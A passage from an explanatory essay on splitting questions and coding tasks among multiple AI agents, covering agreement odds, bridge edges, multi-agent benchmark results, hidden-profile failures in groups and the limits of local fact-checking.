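Suppose each branch chooses depot charging with probability 0.6, roadside charging with probability 0.3 and a mixture with probability 0.1. Three branches then agree with probability 0.216 + 0.027 + 0.001 = 0.244. Five branches agree with probability 0.080, or about one time in twelve, even though most branches choose the depot. If three branches also have to agree on a second, unrelated choice with the same probabilities, they agree on both about 6% of the time.

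The formula assumes that the branches choose independently and with the same probabilities. Copies of one language model are unlikely to choose independently, because they share tendencies. If the same option were most likely for every copy, and each copy always took its most likely option, they would always agree. The formula also counts every disagreement, though some are harmless.

Copies of the model may choose different charging methods because one is asked about buses and another about chargers. Suppose the copy that prices buses chooses depot charging with probability 0.8, roadside charging with probability 0.1 and a mixture with probability 0.1, because most of the buses it finds have large batteries. The copy that prices equipment mostly finds advertisements for fast roadside chargers, so its probabilities are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. If they choose independently, they agree with probability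 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.24. If each always takes its most likely option, they never agree, so making the model more consistent in this way would make the copies agree less often.

### When is a split cheap?

A crossing constraint does little harm if the branches can satisfy it by exchanging a small amount of information. Each branch could return a price for every charging method, in millions:

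| Charging method | Buses | Equipment | Building work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depot | 40 | 7 | 12 | 59 |
| Roadside | 32 | 15 | 14 | 61 |
| Mixture | 37 | 12 | 13 | 62 |

The total of 67 million combined the depot prices for buses and building work with the roadside price for equipment. With nine numbers, the parent can determine that only depot charging is affordable among the three methods. Each branch can still work out its prices separately, without the others' calculations.

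This works because the branches share only one choice, with three options. Ten shared yes-or-no choices would have 1,024 combinations, and each branch might have to price all of them. Some constraints also involve more than a price. If the council hasn't fixed the timetable, whether a battery is large enough depends on which routes the bus runs and when it can stop to charge. The branch choosing batteries then needs most of what the branch writing the timetable knows, so one node might as well do both.

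In *When Parallelism Pays Off*, Yang, Nie and colleagues (2026) turn this trade-off into a formula for dividing a programming project among agents. For a division P, they add up two costs:

T(P) = W(P) + α × C(P)

W(P) is the time taken by the longest chain of work that has to happen in order. C(P) is the overhead of passing information between agents, and α sets how heavily that overhead counts. Suppose two ten-minute tasks both need the result of a two-minute task. One agent takes 22 minutes. Two agents take 12 minutes plus the overhead of passing the result across, so splitting the work saves time if that overhead is below ten minutes.

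Their system, Co-Coder, estimates how closely files are connected from the names they share, and tries to give closely connected files to the same agent. On ten small projects it passed 68.1% of the tests on average, compared with 56.8% for a version that wrote the files in sequence. It was also 1.81 times as fast and cost 28% less. An earlier tool that runs a team of Claude agents was even faster, but passed fewer tests than the sequential version.

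Before Co-Coder divides the work, a language model outlines the whole project, including the functions in each file and their parameters. This gives Co-Coder an advantage over the city's parent node, because many shared choices are explicit before any agent starts. But a shared choice that isn't reflected in the outline, such as the charging method, would not show up as a connection.

### Bridge edges

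Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When to Use Subagents*, apply a similar idea to the steps of a single agent's work. They count a later step as dependent on an earlier one if deleting the earlier step from the agent's history would lower the expected value of the later action by more than a set threshold. Drawing a line for each dependency produces a graph of the whole task.

A bridge edge is a link whose removal splits the graph into two unconnected pieces. Suppose a task has six steps. Within steps 1 to 3, each step uses the results of all the earlier ones, and the same is true within steps 4 to 6. The only link between the two groups is that step 4 needs the result of step 3. That link is a bridge edge, and the agent could hand steps 4 to 6 to a subagent at that point.

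Yuan and colleagues prove that cutting a task graph at a bridge edge never increases the total context agents carry. Suppose a chain of six steps is cut after step 3, and each step adds one unit of text. A single agent would carry 0 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 units. Two agents would each carry 0 + 1 + 2 = 3 units from their own steps, and the second would also carry the result of step 3 through its three steps, for a total of 9. The proof assumes that somebody knows the whole graph in advance and that agents don't shorten their context as they go. It applies to the amount of text and doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

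The definition is also strict. If two short links connect the same groups, neither is a bridge, because removing one leaves the groups connected by the other. The bus and equipment branches share both a budget and a charging method, so neither link is a bridge, even though a few numbers would be enough to coordinate the branches.

In practice, an agent has to guess where the bridges are before it has finished the task. A method called SAIGE makes this guess during the work. When only one later step seems to need the current result, and the link looks like a bridge, SAIGE starts a subagent for the work on the other side. The main agent waits for the subagent to finish, so the purpose is to keep each agent's context short rather than to run agents in parallel. Subagents look up earlier results when they need them.

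Yuan and colleagues compared SAIGE with a single agent and with three earlier methods for dividing work among agents. With the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the scores out of 100 were:

| Benchmark | Type of task | Single agent | Earlier methods | SAIGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench 2.1 | Command-line work | 76.7 | 67.5–71.5 | 75.5 |
| NL2Repo Bench | Writing a whole software library | 48.7 | 41.0–47.4 | 49.2 |
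| Deep Research Bench II | Research reports | 51.5 | 48.4–54.4 | 55.2 |
| AgentIF-OneDay | Everyday tasks | 53.6 | 52.7–65.9 | 71.8 |

On the two programming benchmarks, all three earlier methods did worse than a single agent, and SAIGE did about as well as one. On the other two benchmarks, dividing the work usually helped. The results were much the same with a second model, GPT-5.6 Luna. When the researchers examined the agents' work afterwards, they found fewer bridge edges, and so fewer places to divide a task cleanly, in the programming tasks than in the research and everyday tasks.

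These results fit the theory but are weak evidence that bridge edges are the reason. Programming differs from writing reports in many other ways. People or models also have to judge which steps depend on which, and those judgments were often wrong. On the everyday tasks, SAIGE's F1 score for finding bridges was 0.66, where 1 would mean it found every real bridge and no false ones.

In one of the failures, the task was to compile the game Doom for a simulated processor. The simulator's memory layout determines how to configure the build, but the division of labour omitted this dependency. One agent kept changing settings that weren't the problem, while another kept rebuilding the program and waiting for a version that worked.

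Adding agents didn't make up for such problems. On the everyday tasks, SAIGE scored 71.8 with at most four agents but 64.0 with six. These tasks had 2.82 bridge edges on average, which would divide them into slightly fewer than four parts. Letting subagents start their own subagents also lowered the score, to 63.2 with three levels. Gandhi and colleagues had more success with deep delegation, but they had trained their agents for it.

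### Agents that build one thing together

People who build AI agents ran into the problem of implicit choices before researchers measured it. In *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, Yan (2025) draws on his experience at Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. He imagines two subagents asked to copy Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird flies between green pipes. The subagent assigned the moving background builds one that looks like Super Mario Bros., and the subagent assigned the bird builds one that doesn't move like the bird in the game.

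Copying the original request into both briefs might prevent this particular misunderstanding. Yan replies that a real request usually develops over a long conversation, and any detail in it might affect how to interpret the task. He therefore wants subagents to see the full record of earlier work. Even with that record, the bird and the background can have different visual styles, because neither subagent can see what the other is doing. He argues that every action carries implicit decisions, and that conflicting decisions produce bad results. He advised letting one agent do the whole job in sequence by default.

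This argument is based on experience and includes no measurements. Yan (2026) also softens his conclusion in *Multi-Agents*, reporting that Cognition now uses several agents successfully, mostly where only one writes code and the others search, review or advise. That is encouraging for factored reasoning, since its nodes answer questions and don't edit anything. But a helper that answers "What would the equipment cost?" has to design a charging system first, so its answer reflects design decisions, as an edit does.

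*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measures how well agents handle such conflicts. It contains 652 tasks based on 12 open-source programming libraries. Each task has two features that can exist in the same program but usually require changes to the same or related code. Two agents each work on one feature in their own copy of the program, and they can message each other at any time. The researchers then merge the two sets of changes and run the tests for both features.

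Agents based on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on only about 25% of the tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent that built both features. Messages between agents reduced conflicting edits but didn't significantly raise the success rate of any of the five models tested. In one case, two agents agreed which lines each would edit but never discussed the values their code should use. Khatua and colleagues distinguish spatial coordination (who edits what) from semantic coordination (whether the parts work together).

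Missing information explains only some of the failures. The researchers read the records of 50 failed attempts and chose a main cause for each. In 42%, one agent had clearly explained its plans, but the other carried on as if that work didn't exist. In 32%, an agent didn't do what it had promised, and in 26% communication failed.

Those models date from 2025, but newer ones have the same difficulty. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 85 pairs of programming requests. In 50 of the pairs, which they call contradictory, both requests change the same code. For example, one user wants a list sorted ignoring capitalization, and another wants the option of descending order. A single program can do both, but the two agents may rewrite the same line differently. In the other 35 pairs, which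 they call complementary, the agents write different parts that have to work together, such as a function and the code that uses its result.

The researchers counted a pair as solved only if the combined program met both requests. They measured token use relative to one agent that received both requests.

| Arrangement | Contradictory pairs solved | Cost | Complementary pairs solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
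| One agent does both | 62% | 1.00 | 86% | 1.00 |
| One agent sees both and delegates each to a subagent | 58% | 1.58 | 77% | 1.18 |
| Two agents, unaware of each other | 16% | 1.17 | 57% | 1.14 |
| Two agents, each told that the other exists | 26% | 1.14 | 60% | 1.21 |
| Two agents that can exchange messages | 20% | 1.42 | 63% | 1.43 |
| Two agents that can exchange messages and see both requests | 56% | 2.74 | 83% | 1.31 |

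In the parallel arrangements, 58% of the failures on contradictory pairs involved two pieces of code that each passed their own tests but could not be merged in any way that passed both sets. Poor programming is therefore not the main reason for the fall from 62% to 16%. Six combinations of other models and software showed a similar gap, averaging 60% for one agent and 19% for two unaware ones.

The setup in the second row of the table is the closest to a tree of questions, because a parent sees the whole task and writes the briefs. With Opus 4.8, it did nearly as well as a single agent. The other models did worse when they delegated, solving 46% of the contradictory pairs on average.

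Mediratta and colleagues chose pairs that conflict, so their results don't show how common such conflicts are. Xia, Wu and Park (2026), in *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, looked for conflicts in ordinary programming work. They had agents separately make the changes in 417 pairs of related changes that developers had made to Django, a widely used web framework. They counted interference only when a test passed with each change alone and failed with the two combined. This happened in one of 834 runs. When they built tasks in which one change altered code that the other relied on, it happened in 105 of 108.

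The low figure may also be misleading, because developers had already reviewed and accepted the original changes and may have removed any conflicts between them in the process. Unreviewed parallel work could fall anywhere between the two figures.

Xia and colleagues also give an example of such a conflict. One agent speeds up a shop's software by saving a copy of each price the software looks up, and makes the existing update function delete the copy when a price changes. Another agent adds a function that changes many prices at once in the main database. Both changes work alone, and they merge without warning. But after the new function lowers a price from 100 to 80, the combined program still returns 100. The first agent's work required every price change to delete the saved copy, but the second agent had no access to that requirement.

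### What the remedies cost

The parent can settle shared choices before it sends out any subquestions, for example by putting "assume depot charging" in every brief, so the branches don't have to agree by chance. Muku (2026), in *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents*, tested this with one agent that changes an invoice program from dollars to cents while another writes code to add up the invoices. With Claude Opus 4.8, the combined program failed in all 15 attempts without coordination, and in all 15 when the second agent received only a vague warning that a teammate might be editing the file. The program worked every time when a planner told the second agent in advance exactly what would change.

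This test is small, and Muku designed both the planner and the benchmark. The successful arrangement also differed from the warning in several ways at once, including how early the information came and how detailed it was. Most importantly, the planner didn't have to detect the conflict, because Muku had specified in advance which files and shared formats each task involved. The city's parent node would have to detect that the charging method matters without such a specification.

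A parent that decides early may also decide badly. If it had told every branch to assume roadside charging, they would have agreed on a plan costing 61 million and concluded that the council couldn't afford electric buses. Yan reports that agents managing other agents have a similar problem. They tend to give overly detailed instructions, which backfires when they don't know the program well. Asking for a price under each option avoids an early decision but takes more work.

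The parent can give each branch a share of the budget. Suppose all three branches assume the same charging method but still propose 40, 15 and 12 million. Reducing each proposal in proportion gives limits of about 35.8, 13.4 and 10.7 million. Any three answers within these limits will fit the budget, and no branch needs to know about the others.

The disadvantage is that the parent doesn't know where savings are possible. Suppose the buses could cost as little as 33 million, but the equipment and the building work can't be any cheaper. A plan of 33 + 15 + 12 = 60 million exists, but two of the branches will report that they can't meet their limits. To set better limits, the parent would need another round of questions to find the lowest possible cost of each part. Programmers can divide up files in a similar way, which prevents clashing edits but doesn't ensure that the code in different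 files works together.

Another option is to let the branches work freely and repair conflicts after recomposition. This avoids planning for conflicts that never occur, but any work that has to change is wasted. Repair also depends on noticing the conflict. In the contradictory pairs, 98% of the failures in which both halves worked separately produced a warning when the researchers tried to merge the halves. In the complementary pairs, 53% of the failures merged without a warning, because the two parts disagreed about something like a name or the form of the data. The overspent budget resembles the first kind of conflict, and the mismatched charging methods resemble the second.

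Automatic repair recovered little in these experiments. For unaware agents using Opus 4.8, it raised the share of contradictory pairs solved from 14% to 16%. For the other models, the average rose from 9% to 19%. The repairs came from a small model that Khatua and colleagues had trained to fix trivial clashes, so a stronger model that was also given both requests would probably do better. A parent that has the whole question could make these repairs, provided the answers include their assumptions.

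Finally, the branches can negotiate. Among the agents using Opus 4.8, most conversations were about the right piece of code, and 59% of those on contradictory pairs reached a concrete agreement. But agents mostly checked for messages at the start and end of their work. They left about a third of the messages unread, and read fewer than a quarter before making their first edit. An agreement reached after that edit may require them to redo work.

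Negotiation went much better when both agents could see both requests. In 85% of the conversations about contradictory pairs, the agents decided who would write the disputed code. Runs where they decided this succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 29% for the others. But this arrangement used 2.74 times as many tokens as a single agent, and the number of possible conversations between pairs of branches grows from 3 with three branches to 45 with ten. It also gives up some of the isolation that makes a tree easy to check. In 15% of the conversations, one agent took over both requests and the other withdrew, so the work was no longer divided.

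## Can every local check pass while the whole answer is wrong?

Two incompatible pieces of code will often fail a test when someone runs them together. There is no such test for whether a city can afford electric buses, so a judge may have to rely on local checks. Under some conditions, these checks are enough to show that the whole answer is correct.

### When local checks are enough

Local checks establish the answer to the root question if four conditions hold:

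- Each step follows from its stated premises.
- Someone has checked every premise.
- Terms keep the same meaning from one step to the next.
- No relevant fact outside a step would reverse its conclusion.

Multiplying 351 by 5019 in parts meets all four conditions. If each product and each sum is right, the total is right, and nobody has to check the whole calculation. In a strict deduction like this one, the fourth condition holds automatically, because no further fact can make a conclusion false if it follows from true premises.

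The guarantee is weaker when a check shows only that a premise is probably true. If a conclusion follows from several premises together, and premise i has probability pᵢ, then

P(conclusion) ≥ 1 − Σ(1 − pᵢ)

Ten premises that are each 95% likely guarantee only that the conclusion is at least 50% likely. If the errors are independent, all ten premises are true about 60% of the time. Each premise could pass a strict local check while the conclusion remains doubtful.

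Most answers about the world also depend on evidence that further evidence could outweigh. In the bus example, one helper had the grid operator's letter (4 megawatts of capacity) and another had the data sheet (60 kilowatts per charger). The parent then reasons as follows:

1. The letter reveals no obstacle.
2. The data sheet reveals no obstacle.
3. So the documents reveal no obstacle.

A checker who sees only the letter will accept the first line, and one who sees only the data sheet will accept the second. But the conclusion is false, because a hundred chargers would draw 6 megawatts.

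If the third line is meant as a strict deduction, it breaks the first condition, since something can be true of each document separately but false of the two together. However, a checker who rejected every step of this kind could never conclude that a set of documents is harmless, even when it is. If the third line is meant as a reasonable conclusion from the evidence so far, it breaks the fourth condition, because the two figures together reverse it. A further fact could reverse the conclusion again. For example, if the bus timetable shows that at most 60 buses ever charge at once, they need only 3.6 megawatts and the connection is large enough.

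This makes the fourth condition much harder to check than the others. A checker can tell whether a step follows from its premises by reading the step, but would have to look beyond it to find what it omits. The parent could add the premise that no combination of documents reveals an obstacle, but then somebody has to check that premise, and neither helper has both documents.

### Contradictions that disappear between agents

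In *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents lose such combinations when they divide up their reading. They used 11 tasks from a legal benchmark, in which agents read business documents and write a report on possible warning signs. The researchers planted 73 conflicts by changing a number in some documents but not in others, so that two documents might give different figures for a company's revenue in the same year. The agents received the ordinary instructions, which did not mention the conflicts.

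The researchers compared three arrangements. In the first, a single agent did everything. In the second, a lead agent could read documents itself and could also start other agents, called workers. In the third, the lead had to give each worker a separate share of the documents and could not read any itself. Three models (GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5) did each task twice under each arrangement, with the same budget, so each arrangement had 438 chances to catch a conflict. Another model judged whether the report flagged the discrepancy and treated the figures accurately.

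| | Single agent | Optional delegation | Required delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents read both conflicting claims | 50.2% | 62.8% | 68.7% |
| Both claims reached the lead | 50.2% | 54.8% | 24.4% |
| Both claims appeared in the final report | 18.3% | 25.8% | 15.8% |
| The report flagged the conflict | 16.2% | 24.2% | 13.2% |

Required delegation let the agents cover more documents, but they caught slightly fewer conflicts. Between them, the workers had read both conflicting claims in 301 cases, but they reported both in only 106 (35.2%). A worker whose documents all give the same revenue figure has no particular reason to mention it. A summary that omits the figure can still be accurate, so it would pass a local check that compares each summary with its documents.

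Zhang and colleagues then grouped the conflicts by whether one worker had read both claims, and compared required delegation with the single agent in each group. When one worker had read both claims, required delegation caught 34.2% of the conflicts and the single agent caught 22.5%. When the claims were split between workers, required delegation caught 10.0% and the single agent caught 18.9%. So dividing the work seems to help when related facts stay together, perhaps because each worker has less to read.

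Even when the lead received both claims, the final report often failed to flag the conflict between them. It flagged 72.2% of conflicts when a single worker had supplied both claims, but only 17.1% (six of 35) when the claims came from different workers. This comparison probably exaggerates how badly leads combine reports, because a worker who reports both claims may already have noticed that they disagree, leaving the lead with little to do.

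Optional delegation had the highest detection rate for all three models, but it is unclear whether the workers caused this. Claude Haiku 5.5 started workers in every run, and its detection rate rose from 15.8% alone to 30.1%. The two GPT models started workers in fewer than half of their runs, and those workers reported both claims in only one of 146 cases per model. GPT-6 Luna's detection rate rose from 17.1% to 19.2%, a difference of three conflicts.

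The harm from required delegation is also less certain than it appears from the pooled figures. The fall from 16.2% to 13.2% is a difference of 13 conflicts out of 438, and the conflicts are not independent because each report covers five to seven of them. Detection fell by 5.5 percentage points for each GPT model but rose by 2.1 points for Claude Haiku 5.5. Required delegation also changed several things at once, since it forced the lead to delegate, divided up the documents and stopped the lead from reading them.

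None of the three models is its developer's strongest, and the study covers only one kind of task and one kind of conflict. The researchers also defined the groups after the runs, by what the workers had happened to read, instead of assigning the claims to workers at random. Claims that one worker finds together may be easier to compare anyway. The single agent's rates of 22.5% and 18.9% suggest this difference in difficulty was modest, but a better test would give the same documents to different workers on purpose.

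Using a single context did not solve the problem. The single agent read both claims in half of all cases, but the number of conflicts it flagged was less than a third of the number of pairs it read. These conflicts were also fairly easy to spot because two documents gave different values for the same quantity, whereas the grid operator's letter and the data sheet don't contradict each other.

### Why groups of people miss what they jointly know

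Psychologists have studied a similar problem in human groups, called a hidden profile, since the 1980s. The group as a whole has enough information to identify the best option, but each member's share favours a worse one.

*Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* gives an example with three judges and two job candidates. Candidate A has six good points and three bad ones, and candidate B has three good points and six bad ones. All three judges know A's bad points and B's good points. The remaining facts are divided among them, so each judge knows only two of A's good points and two of B's bad ones. Each judge prefers B, because they see three good points and two bad ones for B but two good points and three bad ones for A.

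A parent that combined the judges' reports by counting points would make the same mistake. The three reports contain six good and nine bad points for A, and nine good and six bad for B. These totals include every shared fact three times. To find the better candidate, the parent has to see the facts and remove the duplicates. If each judge returns only a preference, the parent has three votes for B and no sign that anything is wrong.

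Stasser and Titus (1985) began this research with an experiment reported in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*. They asked groups of four students to choose a student president from three hypothetical candidates. Candidate A had eight positive attributes and each of the others had four. All three had the same number of negative ones. In 18 groups, every member read everything, and 83% of these groups chose A. In 38 groups, each member read only two of A's positive attributes but all of A's negative ones. The four members together still had the full profiles, but only 18% of these groups chose A.

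The discussions mostly did not correct the members' first impressions. In the groups whose information was meant to favour B, support for B rose from 61% before discussion to 75% after. Although the students had been told that other members might know things they didn't, the discussions made them more likely to remember only the winner's good points, which most had already read, and not the bad points that other members could have told them.

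Stasser and Titus explain this partly by chance. The more people who know a fact, the more likely it is that someone mentions it. If each person who knows a fact has a 30% chance of bringing it up, a group of four will hear a fact that only one member knows 30% of the time. It will hear a fact that all four know with probability

1 − 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.76

People also tend to bring up facts that support what they already prefer, which favours the shared information even more.

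Later research supports the main finding. In 2012, Lu and colleagues combined 65 hidden-profile studies. According to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, they found that hidden-profile groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had the full information. Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch combined 72 studies of information sharing, covering 4,795 groups, and found that teams that shared more information generally performed better. In *Information pooling*, Winquist and Larson (1998) had groups of three work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups talked more about what everyone knew, but the quality of their decisions depended only on how much they discussed facts that only one member had at the start.

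Disagreement might encourage people to bring up such facts, but the evidence is mixed. In the student-president experiment, some groups received information that divided them between B and C, and they were no more likely to discover A. All seven groups that chose A despite divided information had at least two members who preferred A at the start. In a later experiment with 135 groups, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues found that groups made better decisions when their members disagreed beforehand (*Group decision making in hidden profile situations*).

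A tree of questions avoids some of these social influences, since helpers who never meet can't pressure each other to agree. But facts are still distributed unevenly among the helpers. Those who receive the same background text will tend to repeat it in their answers, and a fact known to only one helper reaches the parent only if that helper thinks it's worth reporting.

### The same test with language models

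Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, turned the hidden profile into a test for language models called HiddenBench. In one of its 65 tasks, four agents decide where to evacuate people. All four know that West City lies across a bridge, that East Town lies beyond a tunnel, and that both have supplies or helpers ready. They also know that North Hill has less comfortable shelter and that a mudslide has blocked its walking trails. In addition, each agent knows one of these facts:

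- The river is just below the bridge.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- A massive fire has blocked the supply truck.

Each fact looks fairly harmless alone, like the grid operator's letter. But the first two together rule out the bridge, and the other two together rule out the tunnel. That leaves North Hill, which also has a driveway.

Across the 15 models tested, single agents with all the facts chose correctly 80.7% of the time, but groups whose agents each had some of the facts did so 30.1% of the time after discussion. The researchers also tested people on three of the tasks. Among people who each had some of the facts, accuracy rose from 12.5% before discussion to 38.5% afterwards, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts. On the same tasks, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 0.8% to 23.3%, compared with 73.3% when it had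 all the facts.

Models that reasoned well alone did not always work well together. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 67.1% after discussion. The GPT-5 versions did well when given all the facts, but as a group they did little better than GPT-4.1 Mini, an older and smaller model. These are 2025 models, so the scores may be out of date, but they are a reason not to assume that better individual reasoning will fix the problem by itself.

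Li and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to find out where the groups went wrong. On the three tasks they had tested with people, telling the agents that they might have different information raised the score from 23.3% to 36.7%. Asking them to share all their information raised it to 46.7%. On a sample of 18 tasks, the researchers then added each agent's facts to its first message. GPT-4.1's score rose from 3.7% to 92.6%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose from 17.3% to 98.2%. The agents could therefore use the facts once they had them, but did not reliably mention or ask for them.

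A less drastic change also helped. The researchers had each agent share one or two relevant facts and give one reason why the current favourite might be wrong, for two rounds before voting. GPT-4.1 then scored 80.0% on the 18 tasks and Gemini 2.5 Flash 72.7%. The gains may be smaller elsewhere, because these tasks may have been unusually hard. GPT-4.1 started at 3.7% on them, compared with an average of 32.1% across the benchmark's four-agent tasks. *Consilience* (2026) proposes controlling the discussion as it develops by deciding when to ask for missing evidence, when to challenge a conclusion and when to stop.

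Full disclosure takes only four extra sentences in the evacuation task, but in document review it would mean sending the lead every figure in every document, which dividing the work was meant to avoid. It is also much easier to connect two facts out of 11 than two figures in a stack of reports. This may explain why agents in HiddenBench almost always combined the facts they received, while the leads in Zhang's study usually missed conflicts between different workers' reports.

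HiddenBench also doesn't show how often hidden profiles occur in practice. Most of its tasks were generated with GPT-4.1 and kept only if GPT-4.1 usually answered them correctly when given all the facts and incorrectly when given only some. In many ordinary questions, each part of the evidence points towards the right answer, so a group that shares little will still do well.

### True facts that tell a false story

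Local checks can also miss a false impression that someone creates on purpose. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) gives the example of Amy, whose partner Mike is violent towards her. She leaves him and later goes out with John. If a writer puts the outing before the violence, readers will conclude that the outing provoked Mike. Every event in the story happened, but the order suggests a false cause.

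The researchers built 1,303 sets of texts like this from summaries of books and television episodes. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, divided each summary into events, and the researchers shuffled them. The model then wrote a new story in which the events happened in the shuffled order. To control how misleading each story was, the researchers counted the pairs of events that had changed places and divided by the number of all pairs:

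shuffle degree = pairs in the wrong order / (n(n − 1)/2)

Five events form ten pairs, so swapping two neighbouring events gives a shuffle degree of 0.1. In the researchers' hardest category, the shuffle degree was between 0.05 and 0.15.

They then tested whether automatic evaluators scored the accurate summaries higher than the misleading ones. On their measure, guessing would score 50% and a perfect evaluator would score 100%. FactScore, which splits a text into small facts and checks each one against the source, scored 50.5%. The same language model scored 64.2% when it compared the whole text with the source, so checking facts one by one removed almost all of its ability to tell accurate summaries from misleading ones.

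A stronger model would not fix this problem in FactScore. If every fact is true, even a perfect checker will approve them all. Splitting the text into facts discards the claim that one event came before another, so the checker never evaluates it. In terms of the four conditions, a premise of the story goes unchecked because no single fact contains it.

The researchers' own method, DoveScore, puts the order back. It separates events from descriptions, which don't depend on order. It then checks each fact and compares the order of the events in the text with their order in the source. If α is the share of the facts that are events, the score is

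α × (share of events that are true) × (1 − shuffle degree) + (1 − α) × (share of descriptions that are true)

Suppose a text contains four events and one description, all true, but three of the six pairs of events are in the wrong order. Then α is 0.8, and the score is 0.8 × 1 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6. A method that only counts true facts would give it a perfect 1.

DoveScore scored 65.3%, well above FactScore but barely above the 64.2% for reading the whole text. In the hardest category it scored only 57.9%. All these scores depend on GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, and larger models generally did better at judging whole texts, so a current model would probably do better with both methods. DoveScore also checks only one kind of relation, the order of events, so it would not detect, for example, that two correct cost estimates depend on the same doubtful exchange rate.

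### Checking branches in pairs

A more general remedy is to compare the branches with each other. A checker could receive the answers from two branches, along with the evidence behind them, and ask whether either affects the other. If there are n branches, the number of pairs is

n(n − 1)/2

The council's four subquestions form six pairs, which is manageable, but a hundred subquestions form 4,950. If a checker wrongly reports a problem in 1% of harmless pairs, that many subquestions will produce about 50 false warnings for someone to investigate.

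To check a pair of documents, the checker also needs to know at least part of the root question. If asked only whether the grid operator's letter and the data sheet contradict each other, a careful checker will say no, because a connection of 4 megawatts can run 66 chargers of 60 kilowatts each. Only a checker who knows that the city wants to run a hundred chargers will see the obstacle.

Even a perfect check of every pair can miss a problem that involves three branches. When the three branches proposed spending 40, 15 and 12 million, any two fitted within the council's budget of 60 million, but all three together exceeded it. Where a parent can't add up figures, it would have to check groups of three, which takes far more work because a hundred branches form 161,700 such groups.

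Checking only the pairs that seem likely to matter would take less work. The lines in a graph of constraints would be a good guide to those pairs, but the graph may be missing the hidden dependencies. Each helper could also list the figures it found and what they refer to, so that a program could compare entries for the same quantity. This might have caught many of the conflicts that Zhang and colleagues planted, provided the helpers used the same names. It would not compare the capacity of a grid connection with the power draw of a charger, because those are different quantities.

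Another way to save work is to give one checker all the answers at once. Zheng and colleagues have DoveScore sort events this way because comparing them two at a time would take more computation, but they leave open how much this reduces accuracy. A single checker helps only if the answers contain the relevant details. If the helpers with the letter and the data sheet both return "no obstacle", the checker has no details to compare.

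The parent can instead give the helpers overlapping sets of documents. Suppose there are 100 documents and each helper can read 20. Five helpers can read every document once, but for many pairs of documents, no helper will read both. To cover every pair, the parent can divide the documents into ten blocks of ten and assign one helper to each pair of blocks. There are 45 pairs of blocks, so this takes 45 helpers, and nine of them read each document.

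That is nine times as much reading, and a helper with both documents can still miss the connection. In Zhang's study, required delegation caught only 34.2% of the conflicts when one worker had read both claims. Several helpers would read some of the same pairs, giving more than one chance to catch a connection, but only one helper would read both documents when they come from different blocks.

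## Should subquestions be answered in sequence or in parallel?

Overlapping reading lists are one way to bring related facts together. Helpers can also read each other's answers, but then some have to wait for others to finish.

### Three ways to order the work

Write Q for the root question, q₁, q₂ and so on for the subquestions, and a₁, a₂ and so on for their answers. A stands for whatever a person or model does with the text it receives. If the nodes work in parallel and in isolation, each answer depends only on its own subquestion:

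aᵢ = A(qᵢ)

If they work in sequence, each node also reads the root question and all the earlier subquestions and answers:

aᵢ = A(Q, q₁, a₁, …, qᵢ₋₁, aᵢ₋₁, qᵢ)

A mixed form works in waves. One subquestion can refer to the answer to another, and the parent fills in that answer when it arrives. Each wave consists of the subquestions that have no references left to fill in. The city's parent node might write:

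1. Which charging method suits the city's routes? (4 minutes)
2. How much would 100 buses cost with [answer 1]? (10 minutes)
3. How much would the equipment cost with [answer 1]? (6 minutes)
4. Could manufacturers deliver 100 buses by 2032? (5 minutes)

The questions about charging and delivery form one wave, which takes 5 minutes, and the two cost questions form another, which takes 10.

| | In parallel | In sequence | In waves |
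|---|---|---|---|
| Total time | 10 minutes | 25 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Which nodes know the charging method from answer 1? | None | All later ones | The two that price buses and equipment |
| Which answers can a mistake in answer 1 spoil? | None of the others | All later ones | The two costs |
| Which nodes read the root question? | Only the parent | All | Only the parent |

Answering in parallel is fastest, but the two nodes that estimate costs have to guess the charging method, and independent guesses often disagree. In sequence, later nodes can follow the first one's choice, but the result then depends on which node goes first. The node that prices equipment may pick roadside charging, which takes the plan over budget, while the node that prices buses may pick depot charging, which the city can afford. Both plans are consistent, and a reader couldn't tell from either one that a different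 order would have given a different answer.

Mistakes can also spread further when subquestions are answered in sequence. Suppose that each of five answers has a 10% chance of going wrong by itself. In parallel, an average of 0.5 answers will be wrong. If each answer builds on the one before, and a wrong answer spoils all the later ones, the average rises to about 1.3. The chance that all five are right is 0.9⁵, or 59%, in both cases. But after a mistake in a sequence, the later answers tend to be consistent with it, so the parent is less likely to notice a conflict. A real sequence may do better, because later nodes have more context and can sometimes correct earlier ones.

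Finally, a root question can contain a hint about the answer. If the council adds that the mayor is sure the plan is affordable, every node in a sequence reads this before estimating a cost. In the other two arrangements, only the parent reads it.

### What the early prompting methods passed on

In 2022 and 2023, researchers tried several versions of these procedures on language models, mostly to improve accuracy on multi-step questions. Current models often break problems down without special prompts, so the methods are now mainly of historical interest. They still show the many ways to divide up the context.

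In least-to-most prompting, a model lists simpler subproblems and then solves them in order, adding each answer to the next prompt. In self-ask, the model writes a follow-up question, answers it and decides whether to ask another, all in a single context. A search engine can answer the follow-up questions instead, but it receives only the text of each question, so "Who was president then?" won't work unless the model replaces "then" with a year.

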